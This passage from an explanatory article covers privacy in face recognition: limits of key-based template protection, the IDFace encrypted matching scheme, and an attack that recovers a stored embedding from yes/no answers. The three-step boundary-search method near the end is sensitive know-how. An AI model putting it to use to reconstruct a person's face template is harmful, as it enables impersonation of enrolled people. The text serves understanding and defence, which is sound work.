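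The selected keys are safe only against the solver used to select them. An attacker with a better solver might succeed, just as the angle-based solver overturned the earlier results. The accuracy figures also assume that impostors lack the victim's key, because different people's templates in the tests had different keys. If an impostor steals the key, the system has to rely on the face alone.

The keys also limit where the method can be used. The device has to compute the embedding itself or trust someone else with the photo, but remote recognition exists partly to spare small devices that computation. To search through many people, the system would have to apply each person's key to the new embedding, so it would need access to all the keys.

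### Matching encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare embeddings without decrypting them. Older versions were too slow for large searches. One method from 2022, which Kim and colleagues reimplemented, took 48.9 seconds to search a million encrypted embeddings of 512 numbers each. Their own system, IDFace, took between 0.126 and 0.753 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.063 seconds without encryption.

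Most of the gain comes from avoiding multiplication, which is slow on encrypted numbers. IDFace replaces the 341 entries with the largest absolute values in each stored 512-entry embedding with +1 or −1, and sets the rest to 0. It does the same to the new photo's embedding, but keeps between 63 and 341 entries. The server stores the first entries of many people's embeddings together in one encrypted block, the second entries in another, and so on. It computes all their scores at once by adding the blocks where the new embedding has +1, subtracting those where it has −1, and skipping those where it has 0. IDFace also packs several people's values into each encrypted number, which saves space and time.

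The fastest setting lowered the share of true matches accepted on IJB-C from 98.39% to 97.78%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. This loss is much smaller than most of the image-based methods cause. Storage for a million people grew from 2 GB to 4.1 GB. The encryption comes with a mathematical guarantee that someone who steals the database but not the secret key can't learn anything useful from it.

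The guarantee covers only the stored records. The server that does the matching receives each new embedding unencrypted and could regenerate a face from it. Kim and colleagues consider encrypting the embedding unnecessary when the aim is safe storage, as at an airport gate that photographs people anyway. Encryption matters to a bank customer who doesn't want the bank to have an image of their face. Guo and colleagues point to systems that keep the face encrypted throughout recognition, but Ren and colleagues object that these require much more computation.

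IDFace also depends on a second server that holds the secret key and decrypts the scores. An intruder who controls both servers can read everything. The scores are sensitive too, because each one gives a linear equation in the 512 unknown numbers of the stored embedding. Rahimi and colleagues used about 512 queries to recover embeddings from systems that reveal scores.

They then showed that an attacker doesn't even need the scores. Suppose the system answers only "yes" or "no". The accepted embeddings form a ball around the stored one, $f$, and the attack finds its centre:

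1. The attacker tries embeddings of random faces until the system accepts one. With a false match rate of 0.1%, this takes about 1,000 attempts.
2. From that accepted point, the attacker moves in a random direction until the system says "no", then halves the gap 20 times to find a point $q_1$ on the boundary.
3. The attacker repeats the second step until there are 513 boundary points.

All boundary points are equally far from $f$. Setting two of the distances equal, $\lVert f-q_i\rVert^2=\lVert f-q_j\rVert^2$, cancels the unknown term $\lVert f\rVert^2$ and leaves

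$$2f\cdot(q_i-q_j)=\lVert q_i\rVert^2-\lVert q_j\rVert^2 .$$

The 513 points give 512 such linear equations, enough to solve for $f$. The attack takes about 10,360 attempts at a false match rate of 1% and 11,260 at 0.1%. Faces that Rahimi and colleagues generated from the recovered embeddings passed the same system at least 99% of the time. Against a different recogniser and a different photo of the person, 33.6% to 80% passed.

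Encryption can't prevent this, because the attack uses only the answers the system has to give. But the attacker needs to bypass the camera, submit embeddings directly, and make thousands of attempts on one account. A limit of ten attempts a day would stretch the attack to nearly three years, but someone other than the attacker has to enforce it, which is difficult if the attacker runs the service.
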